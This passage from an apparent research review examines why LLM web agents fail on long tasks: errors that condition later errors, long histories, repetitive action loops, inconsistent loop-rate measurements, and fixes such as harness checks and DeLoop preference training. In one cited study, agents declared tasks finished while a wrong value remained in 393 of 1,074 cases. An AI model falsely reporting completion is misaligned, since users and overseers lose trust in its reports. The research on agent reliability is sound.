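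Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers injected more errors into it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training LLMs to continue text plausibly, since a plausible continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at plausible continuation, so size alone would not be expected to prevent this drop in accuracy.

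Thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model focus more on getting the task right than on continuing the text. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh at each turn without referring back to its earlier answers.

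The second reason matters for web agents because many of them, including WebVoyager, keep their earlier thoughts in the history. When Sinha and colleagues prompted ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step and kept that reasoning in the history, self-conditioning remained. A web agent built on a thinking model may therefore lose some of the protection if its harness keeps mistaken thoughts in the history. Nobody has tested this directly on web tasks.

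Asking the models to check their previous total before each turn helped little. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their input sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing all but the most recent turns, a crude form of context compression, worked better. This suits the task because the next answer depends only on the latest total and the new word. But a shopping agent may still need a delivery date that it read ten steps ago.

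### Evidence from agents

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 33% of failures on WebShop, a simulated online shop, resembled it, compared with 48% in a simulated household and 20% on a set of questions that require research. In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewriting its query and paging through irrelevant results.

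These percentages are weak evidence that one error caused the next. The researchers picked out runs whose annotations described repeated mistakes or misjudged progress. A run can contain many mistakes because the first one influenced the others, or because the agent never understood the shop's search function. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to judge individual steps as right or wrong on such tasks, which is why they relied on the artificial task.

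Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, estimates that a programming agent's error rate per step is 7.1 times the normal rate when a failed attempt stays in the history. The estimate comes from a model fitted to results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. If attempts were independent, three should have solved 98.6% of the tasks, but they solved 81.2%. However, an agent that fails a hard repair once is likely to fail it again even with an empty history. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain much of the gap, just as they can make the hazard appear to fall during long tasks.

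*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) compared the same decision with and without a failed attempt in the history. Including a failed tool call and its error message raised the probability that a model would choose that call again, out of four options, from 0.06 to 0.54. This is good evidence that a recorded mistake can cause another, but the six models tested had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most web agents.

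### When one error simply persists

An error can also spoil the rest of a run without making any new error more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, copy some text, mark whether the record's code had appeared before, and increase a counter by one.

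The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs. A list of the codes the model had already seen, which was useful for another part of the task, also caused counting errors in all 20 runs. Neither block had a clear effect on the additions.

In a follow-up, Serval changed one of the model's own past answers so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model carried the wrong value forward and kept adding one correctly. Under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used, it would have made no further mistakes, even though the final count would be wrong. Similarly, a web agent that ticks the wrong delivery box can complete every later step correctly and still place the wrong order.

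A reminder of the true count before each record corrected the model within two steps in all 20 runs. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder, in none with it, and in 19 when Serval replaced it with uninformative text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the right count and four recovered but later went wrong again.

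The reminders came from software that had the right answer, and the model's instructions were to carry the count forward. A website sometimes provides a similar reminder. For instance, a basket page shows the quantity and delivery option, so an agent that opens it before paying can compare them with the user's request.

### A longer history without any mistakes

Web agents also do worse when their history fills with unrelated material. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, took 56 tasks that an agent had already completed and split each into two parts. The second part left out a detail that the agent could find only in its record of the first. In one task, for example, the agent had to remember that the user wanted a cruise from Miami to the Bahamas. Between the two parts, they inserted runs of unrelated tasks until the history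 was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long.

The four models succeeded 40% to 50% of the time without the unrelated runs, but less than 10% of the time in the worst cases with them. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate had fallen from 44.4% to 2.7%, while that of o4-mini, the only reasoning model tested, had fallen from 46.2% to 21.2%. The inserted runs were about other tasks, so the agents could fail without any earlier mistake on the current one.

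When the researchers lengthened the history by inserting unrelated runs, they also moved the agent to the website where the last of those runs had ended. The agent had to remember which site it needed before it could do anything useful. GPT-4.1 failed to return to the site it needed in 72% of its runs, averaged over the different history lengths, and the other models failed in 40% to 48%. Agents often carried on with the last unrelated task. Success dropped sharply as soon as the researchers inserted any unrelated runs, which suggests that the move and the need to recall the site caused much of the decline.

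Loops ended 44% of these runs by GPT-4.1 and 43% of those by o4-mini, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 and 21% for Llama 4. The prompt included an instruction to use the history to break out of loops, but in most cases the agents repeated the same ineffective action until they reached the step limit. The share of runs that ended in loops did not clearly rise or fall as the history got longer.

Serval's ledger gives a cleaner example of decline without self-conditioning. The model's per-step error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although this left just five late errors on each of the two computers. Some of the increase came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier. A web agent has the same difficulty when it must recall a price from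 a page it left long ago.

### When the website holds the error too

The running sum differs from a web task in two ways. The model gets no feedback on its total, whereas a website responds to every action. A wrong total also exists only in the history, so correcting the history removes the error, whereas a box ticked by mistake on a shopping site stays ticked even if the agent's history is corrected.

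In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what follows from the second difference. Their agents used tools to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by finding and committing the right value for each slot. The researchers took 319 runs in which the agent had committed a wrong value, restored the exact state of the grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue with four different versions of the history. They then measured how many of the next few slots still needing a correct value got one.

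| History the model received | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Edited to show that the agent had set the correct value | 43.7% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |

Removing the visible error from the history made the results worse, whereas it should have helped if self-conditioning were the main problem. Part of the reason is that the grid still held the wrong value and the history no longer gave the model a reason to return to it. But most of the loss fell on other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues do not know why. Most of the gain from the truthful note came at the slot it named, where it supplied the answer. A shorter note that pointed out the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

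Feedback from the environment did not solve the problem either. In the original runs that these states came from, the agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of them the grid contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set. Websites give the same kind of feedback. A shop's page shows that the "Pickup by Friday" box is ticked, but it doesn't show that the user wanted delivery.

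Feedback must also be accurate to be useful. In a second experiment with simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the message an agent received after writing to a database. When the write had failed, agents completed 45% of tasks if the message truthfully reported the failure, but 28% if it falsely reported success. When the write had succeeded, a report of success raised the completion rate from 38% to 49%.

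The tasks involved tools and code rather than web pages, and the models mostly continued runs that other models had begun. Still, the results suggest that hiding old mistakes, the remedy in the running-sum task, would not work as well for web agents. Hiding a mistake helps when it exists only in the text, but on a website the agent usually needs to know about the mistake to undo it.

Self-conditioning may still affect web agents, but the closest test on a graphical interface cannot isolate it. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed real mistakes that agents had made on OSWorld, then let another agent take over. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake, but 33.5% when the replay continued for five more steps. GPT-5.1 fell from 23.4% to 11.2%. Bu and colleagues suggest that the longer history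 misleads the agent and that the desktop has moved further from the goal, but their test changes both at once.

However, Duan and colleagues found that once an agent had repaired an error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. A history that contains both a mistake and its repair may therefore help the agent, whereas the histories in the running-sum experiment contained only mistakes.

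## What counts as a loop, and how often do web agents fall into one?

An agent that doesn't correct a mistake may repeat it. It is in a loop when it repeats actions without gaining new information or making progress. Researchers use such different rules for recognising loops that published rates for web agents range from 6% to 71%.

### Kinds of loop

In the simplest kind of loop, the agent repeats the same action on a page that doesn't change. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that keeps clicking a disabled button. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam et al., 2026), a benchmark of 870 data-analysis tasks on websites, describes an agent that ran a search with a filter, then retried the same search for dozens of steps even though the page showed that the filter had not applied.

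An agent can also alternate between two pages, for example by repeatedly opening the same kettle's page from the list of results and going back. Every action changes the page, so a program that only compares each page with the previous one will miss this loop.

Other agents repeatedly press Back or scroll without a clear aim. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that switched between going back and scrolling without settling on a subgoal. Hsu and colleagues found agents that kept scrolling on a page that had not loaded.

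Loops of rephrased searches are harder to spot because no two actions are identical. In *Parallel WebBench*, a benchmark introduced in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), agents must collect several facts from different pages. One question concerned editorial roles at VLDB, a publisher of database research, from 2010 to 2015. One agent found a relevant page in round 3, then in rounds 7 to 12 searched for variants of "VLDB journal editorial board 2010-2015" and got the same page back. A second agent spent 14 rounds on the question and reported finding nothing for any of the six years, although it had retrieved some of the roles several times. The pages used titles such as "founding editor", whereas the agents were looking for "editorial board". Letting the first agent keep a longer history improved its answer but did not prevent the loop.

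### Repetition that helps

An agent can repeat an action without being stuck in a loop. One that clicks "Next" five times to read five pages of results gets new information each time, as does one that opens five kettles' product pages in turn and presses Back after each. Waiting is harder to judge, because two waits on a blank page look the same whether the page is about to load or will never load.

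Sometimes an agent should repeat an action that has just failed. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built test sites where actions such as clicks and text entries randomly failed 35% of the time. Repeating a failed click there works 65% of the time, and only 1.5% of clicks would fail four times in a row. People averaged 10.3 steps per task on these sites, compared with 7.0 on the normal ones. That is close to the 10.8 steps they would need if they repeated every action that failed. On another version of the sites, some items opened only with a double click, so repeating a single click never worked.

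A rule that counts every repeated action as a loop will include some sensible behaviour. A better rule also depends on whether the page changed or the agent learned anything, but a human or another model usually has to judge the latter.

### Loops in the harness

A harness can also loop because of a fault in its own code. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for code that could call a model or a tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, which reads code without running it, flagged 74 possible cases in 6,549 open-source agent projects. The researchers confirmed 68 of these cases, in 47 projects. In one case, the harness kept asking the model for a plan until it received one it could use, with no limit on attempts.

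Common agent frameworks provide limits of this kind. For example, LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and OpenAI's Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns. But developers can leave the limit out, or set it on an inner loop while an outer loop runs without end.

These faults differ from the loops of web agents, because an agent that clicks a dead button until it reaches a 30-step limit is in a loop even though its harness has a working limit. Hou and colleagues excluded repetition not visible in the code and treated loops that page through results as harmless. Their figures therefore measure how often developers forget a limit rather than how often agents repeat themselves.

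### How often researchers find loops

He et al. (2024) already used "navigation stuck" as a category of failure for the WebVoyager agent. This category is broader than a loop, since an agent can also be stuck while trying different things.

Lù and colleagues had six experts review 1,302 runs in which agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL attempted web tasks from five sets. For each run, the experts recorded whether the agent had looped through a sequence of actions that made no progress.

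Their published scores imply that the answer was yes for 584 of the 1,106 test runs, or 53%. The scores compare several LLM judges with the experts and include each judge's recall, the share of the experts' yes answers that the judge matched. On AssistantBench, which has 108 test runs, every judge's recall is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50 yes answers. The same reasoning gives a plausible count for each of the other sets, and the five counts together reproduce the judges' overall recall.

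The implied rate depends heavily on the tasks. It is 34% on WorkArena, which has basic tasks in business software, and 78% on WorkArena++, which combines several such tasks into one. Experts answered the same question about the same models on both benchmarks, so harder tasks alone seem to have more than doubled the rate, though the WorkArena figure comes from only 64 runs.

The measured loop rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4o, given the last page's accessibility tree, found 97% of the loops that experts had identified, and 80% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini, given the last screenshot instead, found only 18.5%. On the same test runs, the loop rate would be about 64% with GPT-4o as the judge and about 11% with GPT-4o mini.

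Hsu and colleagues found much less repetition. They labelled 764 failed runs from several models by hand and attributed 6.4% of the failures to repeating a strategy that had already failed. Using information wrongly accounted for 40.2% and misinterpreting the request for 28.8%. Almost every run received only one label, so a run that contained a loop could appear under another heading. For example, one agent repeatedly tried and failed to set a search field to "Abstract", and the researchers used it to illustrate poor handling of feedback from the page. The 6.4% is therefore better read as the share of failures in which repetition seemed to be the main problem.

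*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* counted only search loops and defined them strictly. A run counted if the agent made at least five searches in a row, every two of which shared at least three content words, learned nothing new from them, and then either ran out of rounds or answered from what it had found before the loop. The study tested four versions of an agent with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks of up to 16 rounds each. Search loops appeared in 25% to 41% of the runs with an incorrect or incomplete answer, which is 17% to 29% of all runs.

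Three of the four versions had received extra training on web tasks. For each of these, at most 12 of the 150 runs reached the round limit, but between 25 and 43 contained a search loop. At least half of the looping runs must therefore have ended with an answer, and looking only at runs that reached the round limit would have missed them.

### The 71% in BrowserForge

The highest rate comes from an analysis Tang and colleagues published in August 2026. They sampled 100 Online-Mind2Web runs by BrowserForge-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots, and gave each run one label.

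| Label | Rule | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Click loop | At least four clicks on the same point with no change to the page | 29% |
| Back loop | At least three uses of Back | 22% |
| Scrolling at the end | The run ends with at least five scrolls in a row | 20% |
| Clean ending | The agent declares that it has finished or gives an answer | 11% |
| Access blocked | The agent's reasoning mentions a CAPTCHA or similar barrier | 9% |
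| Step limit | The run reaches 30 steps without any of the patterns above | 8% |
| No action | The run is empty | 1% |

The first three labels add up to 71%. Tang and colleagues treat every label except the clean ending as a failure, but this conflicts with their main result. Only 11% of the runs ended cleanly, while the model's success rate on the full benchmark was 33.3%.

If the sample is typical, about 33 of its 100 runs succeeded. At most 11 of those ended cleanly, and at most 8 reached the step limit without a loop. The blocked and empty runs presumably all failed. That leaves at least 14 successful runs among the 71 labelled as repetition, so the 71% can't be a percentage of failed runs.

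A successful run could receive one of these labels in at least two ways. An agent could set all the right filters, fail to notice that it had finished, and scroll until its steps ran out, and WebJudge, the judge for this test, could still accept the result. An agent could also be labeled for using Back three times while comparing three products, because the rule applies whether or not the pages were new.

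The click loops are the most convincing part of the analysis because the rule for identifying them requires the page to stay the same. Even so, with a sample of 100, the 29% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Study | Date | Models | Test | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | April 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5-VL | Five sets of web tasks | An expert sees a cycle of actions without progress | 53% of 1,106 runs (implied by the judges' scores) |
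| Hsu and colleagues | 2026 | Several, mixed together | WebDS | An annotator blames the failure on repetition | 6.4% of 764 failed runs |
| *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* | June 2026 | Four versions of an 8B model | Parallel WebBench, 16 rounds | At least five similar searches in a row with nothing new | 17% to 29% of 150 runs |
| Tang and colleagues | August 2026 | BrowserForge-4B | Online-Mind2Web, 30 steps | Repeated clicks, uses of Back or final scrolls | 71% of 100 runs |

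The studies in this table count loops differently, so their figures don't show that BrowserForge-4B loops eleven times as often as the agents on WebDS. If an agent clicks a dead button three times, then finds another route and completes the task, Tang and colleagues would not count a click loop, because their rule requires four clicks. Hsu and colleagues would not have examined the run because it succeeded, and an expert might or might not call it a cycle.

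*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as looping if the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments in at least three consecutive turns. One model did this in 12.4% of its runs, but on command-line cybersecurity tasks, not on websites. Aghzal and colleagues' figure of 10.4% for GPT-5-nano measures something different, because it is a share of failures and covers only actions repeated more than three times.

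Step limits also affect the rates. If an agent had a 1% chance of entering a loop at each step, 15% of its runs would contain a loop by step 16, 26% by step 30 and 63% by step 100. Its loop rate would be about four times as high on a test with a 100-step limit as on one with a 16-step limit.

Some harnesses also end a run when the agent repeats itself, as WebArena's does after more than three identical actions on the same observation. If an agent starts clicking a dead button at step 5 of a 30-step run, this rule stops it within a few steps, whereas without the rule it could make 26 useless clicks. The rule saves time and money, but it also affects what researchers can measure. It records a looping run as a failure even if the agent would have tried something else on its next step, and it lowers the number of repeated actions. Even with this rule, about a fifth of the WebArena agent's actions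 in Shahnovsky and Dror's tests were repeats.

The rule also misses several kinds of loop. It doesn't catch an agent that alternates between two pages, because the agent never repeats an action on the same observation several times in a row, or one that keeps rephrasing its searches, because it never issues the same action twice. But the rule would seldom interrupt a useful retry on sites where actions sometimes fail at random, since four failures in a row are rare even at the 35% failure rate in Bai and colleagues' paper.

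### Frontier models

There appear to be no published loop rates for the strongest models of late 2026 on web tasks. The closest evidence comes from StressWeb, which tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025. Each model attempted 149 tasks on ten purpose-built sites, with a limit of 100 steps.

On the normal sites, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both averaged about 66 steps per task, compared with 7 for people. When some items required a double click and there was no notice of this on the page, the averages rose to 96 and 94 steps, close to the limit, while people needed 7.7. GPT-5.2 still averaged 93 steps when the new rule was stated on the page. Bai and colleagues observed that agents in long runs repeatedly attempted invalid actions without changing their approach.

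They also found exact repeats of an action in 58.4% of runs on the normal sites, and in more than 96% when the rules for clicking changed. These figures aren't quite loop rates, because an exact repeat can be a useful retry or a click on "Next". But random failures can't explain the repeats on the normal sites, which responded reliably to every action. Nor can missing history, since the harness gave the models all their earlier actions and the outcomes.

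## Why does an agent repeat an action that has just failed, and what stops it?

If an agent clicks a button that doesn't work, the page stays the same and the model's next input is almost identical to its last one. That alone could make it click again. The model might also fail to detect that nothing happened, the harness might have dropped the record of the click, or the model might have the record and not use it. The record might even make another click more likely. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

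### The same input leads to the same choice

A model that always picks its most likely action will repeat itself whenever its input repeats. Gumaan tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 24 office tasks such as looking up a contact or setting a reminder. With an ordinary history, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the harness deleted each failed attempt before the model tried again, the share rose to 80%, because the deletion restored the input that had produced the mistake.

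An agent that samples its actions can choose a different one even when its input is the same, but this helps little if the model strongly favours one action. If the agent repeats a failed click with probability $p$ at each step, it makes that click $1/(1-p)$ times on average, including the first, before it tries something else. This is two clicks for $p = 0.5$ and ten for $p = 0.9$.

Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, looked for alternatives at such moments, using OSWorld and models small enough to run locally. When Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B seemed stuck, they told it what to avoid and sampled four next actions. All four were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in only 8.4%. In one run, the agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, and one sampled alternative was to type the web address. But the model seldom changed its approach. In 83.9% of cases, the four actions were of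 the same type, such as four clicks on different points.

### Failing to notice that nothing happened

Tang and colleagues think BrowserForge-4B gets stuck in click loops for a different reason: the agent misses its target, doesn't detect that the page stayed the same, and so doesn't change its strategy. They inferred this from the runs and did not test it.

If they are right, telling the agent that its action had no effect should help. Some harnesses can detect this. The one in *Avenir-Web* (2026) compares snapshots of the page before and after each action, and marks a click or text entry as failed if nothing changed, even when the browser reported no error. After typing, it also checks that the field contains the intended text.

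*WebFovea* tests such messages directly on ten tasks where its agent had kept repeating actions without effect, adding a note to the history whenever the page showed no detectable change. The agent still failed all ten tasks and used the same 400 steps in total. It acknowledged the notes in its thoughts but repeated the actions anyway. The sample is small, but in these runs the agent had the information it needed and did not act on it.

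### When the record disappears

Long runs produce more text than a harness can pass to the model, so many harnesses compress the history. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how this compression affects loops, mainly on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. CodeGym involves no browser, but the agent still acts one step at a time and reads the result of each action.

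Their definition of a loop is strict about what counts as a repeat. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$, $o_t$ the result, and $\kappa$ a function that removes differences in formatting. Each step has a signature

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

and step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. The agent must therefore make the same call and get exactly the same result. A single looping action is enough for a run to count towards the loop rate, whereas the rules for web agents often require three or four repeats.

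To test whether agents repeat calls because they have lost the record of them, the researchers took 300 compressed histories from Qwen3-8B's runs. They made two versions of each, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the model's next action eight times from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

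A second experiment used 150 points after which the model had looped, and varied what the history included about the earlier call.

| What the history contained | Model chose the call |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the call had not happened yet | 73.7% |
| A note that the agent had proposed the call but not made it | 73.9% |
| The same note, plus the result the call would return | 29.0% |
| The agent's actual call and result | 16.5% |
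| The later history with that record deleted | 53.3% |

The result itself accounts for much of the difference, because there is less reason to run a search whose result is already available. The record was also most effective immediately after the call, when the model repeated the call in only 4.9% of samples.

In the compressed runs, the harness kept the instructions and the six latest messages, and replaced everything between them with a summary written by the same model. Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 29.0% to 57.3% with compression at 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% at 2,048 tokens. With compression at 1,400 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped on 61.9% of the affected tasks, compared with 33.1% of the same tasks without compression. Llama-3.1-8B looped about as often either way, in 44.0% of runs with the full history and 43.7% with the compressed one.

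These limits are far smaller than the histories in the long-context web tests described earlier, which ran from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. The increase from 29.0% to 57.3% is good evidence that losing a record can cause loops, but a web agent that compresses its history much later may lose less of what it needs.

*AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how web agents lose information from memory. Some agents keep a short memory that they rewrite at every step, so a fact survives only if the model copies it each time. At 97% reliability per copy, a fact would have only a 54% chance of surviving 20 rewrites. The study found that agents trained to rewrite their memory deleted important facts. They also deleted the website's corrective feedback, and then repeated their mistakes.

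In AMBER, the agent adds one new entry to its memory at each step, and the harness never deletes any. The model learns what to write through reinforcement learning that rewards only task completion. On WebArena Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, AMBER's agent succeeded 4.09 percentage points more often than an agent that rewrites its memory, and it repeated fewer errors. The rewriting agent did as well only when the researchers trained it on much more expensive, curated examples, so the weakness of rewriting is that it is hard to learn.

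AMBER does not guarantee a record of every failure, however. The agent writes its entry after choosing an action but before seeing the result. If a click does nothing, the agent can record this only at the next step, and only if it notices.

### When the record is there but does not help

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history, where every earlier call and result was still in its input, so lost records can't explain those loops. Under compression, 25.2% of runs repeated at least one call that was still in the input word for word, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. Compression therefore seems to have added loops to an existing problem.

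More careful summaries made little difference. Chen and colleagues tried several that listed the agent's past actions, and the agent still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. The rate was highest when the summary kept a ledger of everything the agent had tried. Frontier web agents also repeat actions with a full record available, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did in StressWeb.

One possible reason an agent repeats a failed action is that language models tend to repeat text in their input. In 2022, Xu and colleagues found that the more often a sentence appears in a model's input, the more likely the model is to write it again. They studied ordinary text, in which nothing marked the repetition as a mistake. Gumaan asked whether an error message would counteract the tendency.

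One study compared histories that contained the same failed tool call followed by an error message, a neutral acknowledgement or a false report of success. The call's text accounted for 83% of the increase in the probability of repeating the call. A longer error message that named the correct argument had no measurable effect, but one that quoted the failed call made a repeat slightly more likely. A second identical failure raised the probability further. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the increase.

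This appears to contradict the finding that a record reduces repeats from 48.8% to 3.3%. The results probably differ because of how the failed calls were chosen. Gumaan supplied them himself, and the models had been unlikely to make them, so seeing one in the history could raise its probability a lot but could hardly lower it. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had chosen itself and was often inclined to choose again. When Gumaan let his model make its own mistakes, deleting the record also increased repetition. His models were also much smaller, and within each model family the larger one copied less.

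### Training an agent on its own escapes

If a model doesn't use the record of its actions, training might teach it to. DeLoop takes its training examples from runs in which the agent looped and later did something else. In one such run, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for the next unvisited server and got row 3, column 0. It repeated the search twice and got the same answer, because it had not marked that server as visited. Later in the run, it marked the server.

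This yields a pair of actions for the same situation. Let $x$ now stand for the history just before the looping action. The rejected action $y^-$ is the repeated search, and the preferred action $y^+$ is the first later action that is neither a looping action nor the same call, in this case marking the server. If the agent never leaves the loop, there is no pair.

Chen and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. It minimises

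$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original. The first ratio shows how much more likely the escape has become, and the second does the same for the repeat. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour the escape over the repeat more than it originally did.

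The method needs no human labels and no information about whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs used for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs. However, $y^+$ may be a poor choice, because it only has to differ from the looping action and not be a loop itself. In some pairs it is a final answer that ends the task.

After training, Qwen3-8B's loop rate under compression fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and its average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7. Both halves of the pair mattered, since a model trained only to imitate the escapes still looped in 37.7% of runs. The pairs also had to come from real loops. On a separate set of tasks, the untrained model looped in 66.1% of runs. Brief training on random pairs of actions lowered the rate only to 54.8%, and when that training continued for about as many updates as DeLoop used, the rate was 69.5%.

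The effect carried over to web research on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions that an agent answers by searching documents. Training on the CodeGym pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate there from 22.4% to 6.4%. DeLoop-Mix, which added pairs from a simulated household and command-line tasks, reduced it to 1.2% without changing the model's accuracy. BrowseComp-Plus has no forms or buttons, so these results don't show whether the training would stop an agent from repeatedly clicking a dead link. The researchers also trained one version partly on pairs from WebArena runs, but tested it on CodeGym and the household tasks rather than on websites.

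Their analysis of individual decisions suggests that the model mostly learned to stop sooner. They gave the untrained and trained models 250 histories that had led to loops. After training, the model chose the looping action in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%, and submitted an answer in 24.0%, up from 3.6%. It chose the escape used in the original run about as often as before (19.2%, compared with 20.8%).

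Shorter runs offer fewer chances to loop, but they don't account for the whole improvement. Between steps 5 and 9, 22.3% of the untrained model's actions were looping actions, compared with 4.1% of the trained model's. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2% with training.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on what training can do when records are missing. Suppose that, given everything the agent can see, each working action it takes after compression has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat. If the agent makes no more than $\varepsilon$ looping actions per task on average, the expected number $W$ of such working actions satisfies

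$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, for example, the agent can take at most four working actions on average. An agent that can't tell new actions from old ones can avoid loops only by taking fewer actions.

### Stopping loops without training

A harness can also intervene during the run without changing the model. Chen and colleagues tried several such interventions on the same CodeGym tasks.

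| Measure (Qwen3-8B, compressed history) | Loop rate | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Refuse exact repeats and return the earlier result | 46.7%, counting refused calls | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Ask the model to criticise itself when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
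| Sample actions more randomly | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The blocker prevented nearly all executed loops, but the agent kept proposing calls it had already made. It did so in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The model still had to generate every refused call, so the blocker saved almost no steps. Sampling more randomly gave the highest success rate in the table, even though it increased looping.

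Gumaan found the same pattern with a much smaller model. Preventing the model from writing any call that had already failed cut exact repeats from 31% to 8% of failed actions, but the model still solved only 42% of tasks, the same as before. Telling it not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition but raised success to 58%. Gumaan could not explain this improvement, which was measured on only 24 tasks.

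Ending a stuck run saves money but cannot complete the task. In *WebFovea*, a rule that stopped the agent after six steps without a change rescued no runs and cut off one that would have succeeded, so the developers removed it.

*VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes a harness that tries to redirect the agent. If the same action repeatedly leaves the screen unchanged, the harness prompts the agent to interact another way, for example through a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times without progress, the agent must change its overall strategy. A separate model also checks the recent steps for longer patterns.

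Lee and Choi adapted this idea for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, using text warnings alone. The agent repeated exactly the same action after 61.5% of warnings. The warnings still raised its success rate on OSWorld from 35.3% to 37.0%.

Lee and Choi's method, CANDID, removes the repeated action from the model's options. Its rules flag a possible loop when the agent is about to act on roughly the same point for the third time within a short window, or to repeat a short cycle of actions. The model then checks whether it is stuck. If so, the harness samples four alternatives, discards any that match the loop, and lets the model choose among the rest. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the success rate from 32.8% to 34.8%, averaged over five runs of 361 tasks. For the 30B model, they also added a check against declaring the task complete too early, and the success rate rose from 35.3% to 38.8%.

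The third repeat was a sensible threshold. When the rules flagged an action on its second occurrence, the 8B model's success fell back to 33.0%, probably because the harness interrupted useful repetition. CANDID also depends on the model having a good alternative. If all four samples repeat the mistake, the harness has to let the original action through.

### Moving the error message

Repeating a failed action is sometimes the right response. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguished three kinds of tool error. An agent should retry after a temporary fault, correct an incorrect argument, and tell the user when access is refused. They then varied where the error appeared in the model's input.

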